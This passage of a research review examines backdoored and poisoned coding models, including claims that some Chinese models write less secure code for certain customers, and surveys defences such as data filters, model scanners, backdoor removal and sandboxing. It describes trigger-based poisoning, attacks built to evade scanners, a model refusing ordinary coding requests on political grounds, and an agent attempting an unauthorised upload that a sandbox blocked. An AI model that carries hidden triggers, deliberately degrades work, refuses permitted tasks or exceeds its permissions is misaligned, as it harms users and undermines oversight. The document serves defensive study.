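The American results are harder to explain as censorship than the Tibetan ones. Chinese developers have a reason to train models to avoid Falun Gong, but a secret-storage service for a US defence contractor is not a banned political subject. A state could have a motive to weaken the software of American defence companies, and the developer of an open-weight model has all the access needed to make it write insecure code. *Sleeper Agents* had already shown that a model can learn to write vulnerable code under one condition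 and secure code under another.

A small effect could still be deliberate. An attacker who wanted to avoid attention might make the model produce a common mistake slightly more often, because each flaw would look accidental.

But such an attack would gain its sponsor very little. Most of the Chinese contractor's apps were hackable too, and criminals or rival states could exploit the same flaws in the American ones. Attackers who control the weights can create much larger gaps. *Poison with Style* showed gaps of more than 60 points for several weaknesses. It would also be odd for a sponsor with influence over the whole industry to leave Kimi out.

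Security instructions did not close Hirundo's gap, but that is weak evidence of a backdoor. In Kabanov's study, a similar instruction improved the leading models' results by only 1 to 8 points on tasks set in real code repositories, and nobody has suggested that those models were sabotaged.

### Reasons to suspect a side effect

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained its model specifically to write insecure code. It suggests that the cause may be *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model to behave in one way unexpectedly changes its behaviour in unrelated areas. Chinese rules require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". A model trained to comply might learn to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad, and that association might affect any work that mentions them, including code.

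DeepSeek-R1's refusals fit this explanation. It declined to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after producing a detailed plan for the program in its reasoning. If training can make a model abandon a task, it might also make the model do the task badly. In an example from Booz Allen, MiniMax's reasoning referred to a rule against military assistance, but the model still wrote the requested air-defence code, which tried to load six software packages that did not exist. This was a single response, though, and the rule was about military work rather than China.

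Hirundo's modified version of Qwen3-Coder provides the most direct test of whether political training caused these gaps. According to Antipov, the company retrained the model to remove its alleged political alignment without using any programming tasks or customer descriptions. After the retraining, 56% of apps for the American contractor were hackable, compared with 55% for the Chinese one. Leaks affected 26% of apps for the Hong Kong group and 30% of neutral ones. If the political retraining alone closed the gaps, the original political training may well have caused them.

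The evidence for this is weaker than Luria's claim of proof suggests. The gap between the two contractors shrank by 10 points, give or take about 14, so the change could be due to chance. The change for the Hong Kong group is clearer, at 14 points, give or take 12. Neutral customers' apps also improved, with leaks falling from 37% to 30%, so the retraining did more than remove a reaction to certain customers. The Chinese-language edition of the anoni.net review adds that the American contractor still did significantly worse than neutral customers on one measure. A useful control would be a copy of Qwen3-Coder given the same amount of retraining on an unrelated subject.

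Hirundo also has a commercial reason to find both a problem and a cure, because it sells this kind of modification. Leybovich (2026), in *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias*, announced patched versions of 17 more models. The original models, which decide what other AI systems may do, were built on Qwen and were more likely to restrict a request if it concerned China. This supports the idea that political training can spread to other uses. However, Google's equivalent model showed a smaller bias in the same direction, so such a bias is not always evidence of Chinese influence.

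Kimi is also a problem for this explanation, because it refused politically sensitive requests, as the other Chinese models did, but its code was no less secure for a US agency. Political training evidently does not always have this side effect.

### Public data and the wording of prompts

A model might also pick up the association from public code or text. An outsider could have planted it there, but nobody has shown any such files. It could also arise without an attacker, for example if small activist groups tend to publish amateurish code. In that case, models from other countries that trained on similar data should show similar gaps. Claude's change in the opposite direction is some evidence against this, but it is only one model, with its own post-training. Western models' rates with the political phrases would have been a better test, but CrowdStrike's report gives only their rates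 without them.

Developers can also introduce the behaviour by training a model on another model's answers. CrowdStrike tested a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training Meta's Llama on R1's responses, and its biases were often more extreme than R1's. Anyone who trains a model on R1's output might unintentionally reproduce the problem.

Politically neutral changes to a prompt can affect the security of the generated code. *The Language of Security* (2026) removed one grammatical part at a time from coding requests and found that this significantly changed how often open models wrote insecure code. *When AI Takes the Wheel* (2025), a study of AI-written browser extensions, found that more detailed descriptions made most models' code more vulnerable. Adding "for a US federal agency" to a prompt that names no customer changes the prompt's length and the type of organisation as well as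 the country, any of which could affect the code's security. Hirundo's comparison of two defence contractors avoids most of this problem. Booz Allen had a similar control available, a Chinese central government agency, but did not use it for its headline figure.

### Telling the causes apart

Repeated tests can help distinguish a backdoor from a confused agent, as they did after an incident in October 2026. *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (Wes, 2026) describes how another Alibaba model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, was supposed to write a security rule for the AI company Cohere but tried to upload a test string to an Alibaba Cloud address. Cohere's sandbox blocked the connection. The attempt looked like a backdoor sending data to China. Researchers replayed the moment 64 times for Check Point's *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026), and Wes reports that the destinations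 varied. A backdoor for stealing data would normally need an address the thief controls, so the variation makes a confused agent more likely.

Insecure code doesn't show whether someone planned it, because a missing access check looks the same either way. If deliberate alteration and an unintended side effect would produce the same code, more tests of the same kind could confirm that a gap between users is real, but they wouldn't help identify the cause. That requires tests in which the two causes would produce different code.

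| Possible cause | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance or choice of prompts | The gap disappears with new tasks and different wording | Outsiders find the same gap using tasks and comparisons they fixed in advance |
| Public data | The gap is already present after pretraining, and in other developers' models | The gap appears only during post-training |
| Side effect of political training | Political training without any code creates the gap in a clean model | The same training repeatedly fails to create it |
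| Deliberate alteration | Training files or instructions pair particular customers with flawed code | Repeating the documented training, without any such files, produces the same gap |

Outside researchers could do the work in the first row now, and the work in the third row if they had enough computing power. The second row requires checkpoints from before and after post-training, which developers do not always publish. For the last row, investigators would need the developer's training records or a witness. Neither CrowdStrike's nor Booz Allen's report includes a reply from the developers whose models it tested, and the anoni.net review had found no response from the Qwen team to Hirundo's results by 1 November.

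## Tests of filters, model scanners and code review

A company that uses a coding model seldom has the training records to find out why the model writes insecure code, but many defences can be used without knowing the cause. The stage at which a defence acts mostly determines which attacker it can stop.

| Defence | Training-data attacker | Weight attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Filters and provenance checks on training data | Yes, if the developer applies them | No, because this attacker chooses the data |
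| Hashes and signatures on model files | No, because an honest developer would sign the poisoned model | Only one who swaps the file after release |
| Scanning or repairing the finished model | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewing the code that the model writes | Yes | Yes |
| Limiting what an agent may do | Yes, for harmful commands | Yes, for harmful commands |

### Filters on training data

Schuster and colleagues tested two filters that others had developed for image classifiers. Both use a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes an example. Activation clustering sorts examples into two groups by their activations and treats one group as poisoned. The spectral signature method finds the directions in which the activations vary most and flags the examples that lie furthest along them. The researchers set up both filters with the attacker's own poisoned files, an advantage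 no real defender would have.

The table shows the preprint's results for the untargeted attacks. "Caught" is the share of insecure settings that the filter flagged, and "false alarms" is the share of harmless code elements that it flagged in the same files.

| Model and setting | Clustering: caught | Clustering: false alarms | Spectral: caught | Spectral: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, encryption mode | 92.0% | 18.7% | 90.0% | 89.3% |
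| GPT-2, protocol version | 75.0% | 53.2% | 45.0% | 66.1% |
| Pythia, encryption mode | 64.0% | 14.1% | 47.0% | 51.1% |
| Pythia, protocol version | 0.0% | 54.0% | 100.0% | 20.5% |

Neither filter was reliable. Even the best result, in the last row, would be awkward to use on a whole corpus. The attacker supplied roughly 0.7% of the code, so if the false-alarm rate were the same everywhere,

poisoned share of flagged code = 0.007 ÷ (0.007 + 0.205 × 0.993) ≈ 3%

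The developer would discard a fifth of the clean code to get rid of the poison.

Improta (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, tested the same two methods on poisoning without a trigger, along with Semgrep's free code scanner. The training set had 1,200 English descriptions paired with Python code, and between 5% and 20% of the pairs contained insecure code. The study scored each method by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged examples that really are poisoned) and recall (the share of poisoned examples that the method flags):

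F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

With 20% of the data poisoned, the best filter scores were 0.34 for spectral signatures, 0.40 for activation clustering and 0.70 for Semgrep, where 1 is perfect. One version of activation clustering wrongly flagged 61% of the examples in a clean data set as poisoned.

Semgrep's F1 score rose from 0.40 to 0.70 as the poison rate went from 5% to 20%, but the share of poisoned examples it caught rose only from 58% (35 of 60) to 62% (149 of 240). The score improved mainly because there was more poison to find and because false alarms fell from 80 to 38. The poisoned examples replaced clean ones, so some of the code that had caused false alarms was probably removed with them.

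A developer could probably tolerate Semgrep's false alarms, which affected about 7% of the clean examples at the 5% rate. The poisoned examples Semgrep missed are a bigger problem, especially because attacks such as CodeBreaker use code designed to get past scanners.

Hu and colleagues argue that filters for pretraining data need near-perfect recall, because a small amount of poison may be enough. That is a fair conclusion from the gibberish experiments, but their own results are more encouraging for defenders. With a tenth of the poison, the rare-string backdoor in their largest model almost stopped working. A filter that caught 90% of the poisoned documents might have removed most of the danger, unless the attacker published ten times as many. But this result comes from single runs and may not hold for the natural trigger.

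Provenance checks examine where a file came from rather than what it contains. Hu and colleagues suggest preferring trusted sources and giving anonymous web text less weight, but they did not test either measure. Carlini and colleagues proposed a narrower check for image data sets, which compares a file's hash with the one recorded when the maintainer listed it. A file that an attacker poisoned before it was listed would pass.

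### Hashes and signatures on model files

A hash can reveal that an intruder changed a model file after its release. An intruder who controls the download page could also replace the published hash, so a signature is safer if the publisher keeps the signing key elsewhere. Signatures can also expose impostors such as the makers of PoisonGPT, who could not have signed the model with EleutherAI's key.

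Neither check helps if the signer is malicious, or if an honest developer trained on poisoned data and then signed the result.

### Scanning a finished coding model

A user who has only a finished model can test how it behaves. Yan and colleagues built CodeScan, a scanner that works without the weights, the training data or the trigger. It relies on the fact that poisoned models tend to finish the implanted code once given its first token, even without the trigger.

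A CodeScan user names a type of weakness and supplies 20 ordinary prompts for which a clean model writes secure code. For each token in a vocabulary, CodeScan adds that token to the end of every prompt and collects the completions. It compares the structure of the completions line by line, ignoring details such as variable names. If many of them share a structure, a language model (OpenAI's GPT-5 mini) checks whether that structure contains the weakness. This check is needed because a clean model's completions can also share a structure. For example, most clean models will complete a list of months when given the start of it.

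The researchers tested CodeScan on 117 models, using four attacks and three types of weakness. The main comparison covered 84 poisoned models and 27 clean ones, all with about 7 billion weights. It compared CodeScan with BAIT, an earlier scanner for general language models, and with a simpler method that gave every batch of completions straight to GPT-5 mini.

| Method | F1 for the three weaknesses | False alarms on clean models | Average time per scan |
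|---|---|---|---|
| CodeScan | 0.97, 1.00, 0.98 | 2 of 27 (7.4%) | 58 minutes |
| GPT-5 mini alone | 0.91, 0.98, 0.98 | 3 of 27 (11.1%) | 176 minutes |
| BAIT | 0.24, 0.06, 0.22 | 19 of 27 (70.4%) | 272 minutes |

CodeScan flagged all 84 poisoned models and, judging by its precision figures, identified the right insecure code in 81 of them. GPT-5 mini did almost as well by itself, so CodeScan's main advantage over it is speed.

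The false-alarm rate is uncertain because there were so few clean models. Two false alarms among 27 clean models is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 24%. At the measured rate, a company that scanned 1,000 models, one of them poisoned, would get about 74 false alarms along with the real one. It would have to investigate them all or reject many good models.

The user also has to guess which weaknesses the attacker chose. Guessing is reasonable for a short list of common mistakes, but a clean result does not rule out weaknesses that are not on the list. The test prompts came from a data set released with one of the attacks, so they may have suited the implanted behaviour better than prompts from someone unfamiliar with the attack. CodeScan looks for insecure code in short completions, and the researchers did not test it on agents backdoored to run harmful commands.

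### Looking inside the weights

With an open-weight model, a defender can also examine the weights. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) gave a language model one-page summaries of how individual fine-tuning updates had changed another model. The reviewer flagged 40 of the 47 updates that contained a backdoor and none of the 80 clean ones. Given the same summaries, Google's Gemini 4 Argon flagged 42 backdoored updates and 1 clean one, while a smaller open-weight reviewer flagged none.

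When the reviewer read a summary of the adapters' weights, it found none of the 48 with backdoors. When it read a comparison of the models' outputs instead, it found 41 of them and wrongly flagged one of 48 clean adapters. The backdoors were working, but the weight summary didn't reveal them. One of the summary's main tables covered a part of the network that these adapters leave unchanged, so a better summary might reveal more.

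Comparing weights also requires a trustworthy earlier version. A company can compare its own model before and after fine-tuning, which could reveal an attack through the fine-tuning data. It can also compare a copy modified by someone else with the original. If the original developer planted the backdoor, or it came from poisoned pretraining data, both versions will contain it.

### Removing a backdoor

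Schuster and colleagues also tried to repair poisoned models by fine-pruning, which deletes the parts of a network that are least active on clean data and then trains the rest on more clean data. In the preprint, this worked well against altered weights. The share of files in which GPT-2 suggested ECB first fell from 75.3% to 0.0% in the untargeted attack and from 60.2% to 0.0% in the targeted one. Fine-pruning was less reliable against files added to the training data. In one case, the share of files in which the model suggested the old protocol version first rose from 0.8% to 50.2% after the repair. Fine-pruning also lowered GPT-2's general accuracy to about 89%, barely above the 88.5% of the older Pythia design.

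Newer methods try to remove less of the model. Antipov reported on three in November 2026. One finds and removes the directions in an adapter's weights that carry the backdoor's influence, which cut attack success from nearly 100% to below 10%. Another sends suspicious behaviour into a separate block during fine-tuning, and the developer switches that block off before release. In most tests, this reduced attack success from 100% to 0–10%. The developer has to set up the block before training, so the method helps against poisoned fine-tuning data but can't repair a model that someone else has already altered.

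The third method, from Li and Kim's *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* (2026), is for a user who doesn't know the trigger and has no clean copy of the model. According to Antipov, the user makes several copies of the suspect model and plants a different backdoor in each. Components that change in all the backdoored copies, but not in control copies, probably help to turn triggers into bad behaviour. The user suppresses those components, then trains the model briefly on ordinary tasks to restore its quality. Li and Kim say the method defeats at least five types of attack, and Antipov reports that the tests included attacks that add dangerous fragments to code. The method should work against either attacker if the original backdoor uses the same components as the artificial ones.

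*LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for repairing adapters without changing the base model. The paper reports that the method worked against five attacks on three models and built each patch in less than 20 seconds.

*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives more direct evidence about code. It tests a defence that searches for the trigger, then uses what it finds to retrain the model on 512 clean prompts. The defence reduced the success rate of a backdoor that inserts code to zero in both models tested, while the average quality score hardly changed (3.57 before, 3.56 after). When the attacker trained one model in a way meant to resist the defence, the attack's own success rate fell from 82% to 6%. These are diffusion models, which fill in missing words across a whole passage instead of writing one token after another, so the method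 may not transfer to ordinary coding models.

Removing a backdoor can damage a model's other safeguards. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) calculates a backdoor direction from average activations at one layer of the network. If μₜ is the average for prompts with the trigger and μₒ the average for ordinary prompts, then

δ = μₜ − μₒ

*b* = δ − [(μₒ · δ) ÷ ‖μₒ‖²] μₒ

The second line removes the part of the difference that lies along the model's ordinary activity. Deleting *b* from the weights weakens the backdoor but also makes the model less safe, because *b* overlaps with directions that the model uses to refuse harmful requests. The paper therefore derives two edits designed to leave refusals intact.

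The defender needs prompts containing the trigger to calculate μₜ, but someone who has just downloaded a suspicious model is unlikely to have any. A scanner that recovered the trigger would solve this problem. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and coauthors present such a scanner for backdoors like those in *Sleeper Agents*, in a paper announced in the Berkman Klein Center's *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026).

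*Backdoor in the Loop* (2026), however, found that training on clean data did not remove backdoors from retrievers, the models that pick documents for a search agent to read. The defender trained the retrievers on 27,500 clean examples, with or without first pruning 30% of the weights. Either way, the trigger still lowered answer scores by about 29 to 30 points on one benchmark and 23 to 24 on another. Retrievers differ from code generators, but clean training alone also failed to remove the backdoors in *Poison with Style* and in the agents that Hu and colleagues trained.

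### A limit on what testing can prove

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in *n*, a security setting similar to the length of a cryptographic key. The paper is about classifiers, which sort inputs into categories.

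- *The tester can only send inputs.* If secure digital signatures exist, the trainer can make a backdoored version of any classifier such that an efficient tester has only a negligible chance of finding even one input on which the two versions differ.
- *The tester has the weights and the training data.* For two simple kinds of model (random Fourier features and networks with one layer of random ReLU units), the trainer can make the backdoored model indistinguishable from a clean one. Every efficient test *D* then satisfies

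|Pr[*D*(clean model) = 1] − Pr[*D*(backdoored model) = 1]| ≤ negl(*n*)

Here negl(*n*) is a quantity that shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial in *n*. The result for the first kind of model assumes that certain lattice problems are hard to solve, and the result for the other assumes the same of a statistical problem called sparse principal component analysis.

The theorem concerns a weight attacker, not a web contributor, because the trainer has to construct the backdoor deliberately. It doesn't show that backdoors made by ordinary fine-tuning are undetectable, so it is consistent with CodeScan's success. But it means that no efficient scanner can certify every model as clean, however well it detects known attacks.

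*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extends earlier work on undetectable backdoors to deep networks and language models. It relies on a stronger assumption than the earlier work, and its trainer releases the model in a cryptographically scrambled form, which is not how people usually publish open weights.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) considers a defender who only has to recognise the trigger when it arrives. This defender can succeed if the attacker's method must work for a randomly chosen trigger and the model belongs to a class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting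 it. Its proofs require the correct answers to follow a simple mathematical pattern, such as a nearly linear function. Nobody has shown that writing secure programs follows such a pattern.

Faster algorithms for hard problems would not necessarily undermine the theorem. Secure signatures exist if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. An algorithm that solved the logic problem 3-SAT in polynomial time would rule out one-way functions, but whether such an algorithm exists is the P versus NP question, which is still open. A faster algorithm that still took more than polynomial time could, at most, force the attacker to use larger keys. It also would not by itself give a polynomial-time solution to the lattice and statistical problems behind the result about visible weights.

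### Programmers as reviewers

When a model only suggests code, a programmer can reject a bad suggestion. Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, tested how often professionals do. They recruited 30 developers from three companies, with an average of ten years' programming experience. Ten used a completion tool, which continued code as they typed, ten used a generation tool, which wrote code from an English description, and ten had no AI tool. Both tools ran on a CodeGen model with 6.1 billion weights, which the researchers had poisoned without telling the developers.

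Each developer had to encrypt personal data, query a database and run a system command. The encryption task involved two security choices and the other tasks one each, making four in all. The table shows how many developers wrote insecure code and, in brackets, the share that came from the tool's poisoned suggestion.

| Security choice | Completion tool | Generation tool | No tool |
|---|---|---|---|
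| Encryption key | 80% (40%) | 100% (90%) | 44% |
| Encryption mode | 30% (30%) | 80% (80%) | 11% |
| Database query | 80% (30%) | 90% (90%) | 90% |
| System command | 50% (30%) | 70% (70%) | 20% |

Across all four choices, poisoned code got into the finished work in 33 of 40 cases with the generation tool and 13 of 40 with the completion tool. Users of the generation tool mostly skimmed its code and checked that it ran. Users of the completion tool often looked for examples online first, so they already knew what they wanted to write before they saw a suggestion. One of them had picked a safe encryption mode but accepted ECB from the tool while trying to fix an unrelated error.

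The database task shows why the group without a tool is important. Nine of the ten developers in that group wrote an insecure query, so the poisoned tools made no visible difference to how many queries were insecure. But the study had no group with an unpoisoned assistant. Clean models also suggest insecure code, so some of the gap between the groups may come from relying on any assistant, poisoned or not.

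Security expertise did not reliably help. None of the eight security specialists who used a poisoned tool wrote a safe encryption key, compared with two of the 12 other developers. Several specialists knew about the risks but said they had concentrated on getting the program to work in the time available. Oh and colleagues also surveyed 238 people, mostly computer science students, and asked them to find the flaw in each of two short pieces of code. Only 20 (8.4%) found both.

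Ryu and colleagues ran a smaller study with 21 participants, most of them graduate students with security training. Each used ChatGPT to write one program that stores website comments and another that encrypts text. The tampering was in the ChatGPT account or the browser rather than the model, but participants had the same task of spotting insecure code. Seven of the eight in the account group and 10 of the 13 in the browser group submitted code with both planted flaws. They had no time limit, so a deadline can't explain the result.

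Two participants noticed something odd, but neither recognised an attack. Participants who had previously considered that ChatGPT's output might be malicious missed somewhat fewer flaws (correlation −0.44). With only 21 people and several other factors tested, that could easily be chance. This study had no untampered group either, so it doesn't show how many of the same mistakes ChatGPT or the participants would have made anyway.

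Both studies tested people working alone on a small, unfamiliar task. A software company may also run automatic security checks and have a second programmer review each change, but neither study measured how much these steps would help.

Language models can do some of the checking, and they have improved quickly. Yan and colleagues collected 300 pieces of vulnerable Python code that GPT-4 had disguised, half of them to get past conventional scanners and half to get past GPT-4 itself. Without a hint, GPT-4 found the weakness in 36% of the first group and 12% of the second. GPT-5 mini found it in 94.7% of each group. But every sample was vulnerable, so the test didn't measure how often these models flag safe code. A reviewing model may also have been poisoned, which is a good reason to use one from a different developer.

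### Agents that act without approval

A coding agent may edit dozens of files and run commands before anyone looks at its work. The programmer can still review the changes for insecure code before release, though there may be far more to read than in these studies. But that review is too late to stop a harmful command, which may already have deleted the project or sent out a password.

Hu and colleagues therefore recommend checking actions before they run. A company can put the agent in a sandbox (a closed-off environment), give it only the permissions its task requires, limit it to a list of allowed commands, ask a person to confirm risky ones, or have another model screen them. These measures apply to both attackers because the agent has to issue the command whether the backdoor came from poisoned data or altered weights, and they don't depend on finding the trigger. Hu and colleagues did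 not test them on their poisoned agents, and *Kerkoporta* left out cases in which a person intervenes.

In at least one practical case, Cohere's sandbox stopped an upload that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next attempted, and it would have done so whether the cause was a backdoor or a confused agent.

Asking a person to confirm each risky command is probably weaker than setting a fixed limit on what an agent can do. The developers in these studies accepted code because it seemed to work, and someone who sees dozens of confirmation requests a day may approve them just as readily. Fixed limits also leave a gap, because an agent needs permission to edit the project's code. A sandbox that blocks every suspicious connection will still let the agent write a weak encryption setting into a file.
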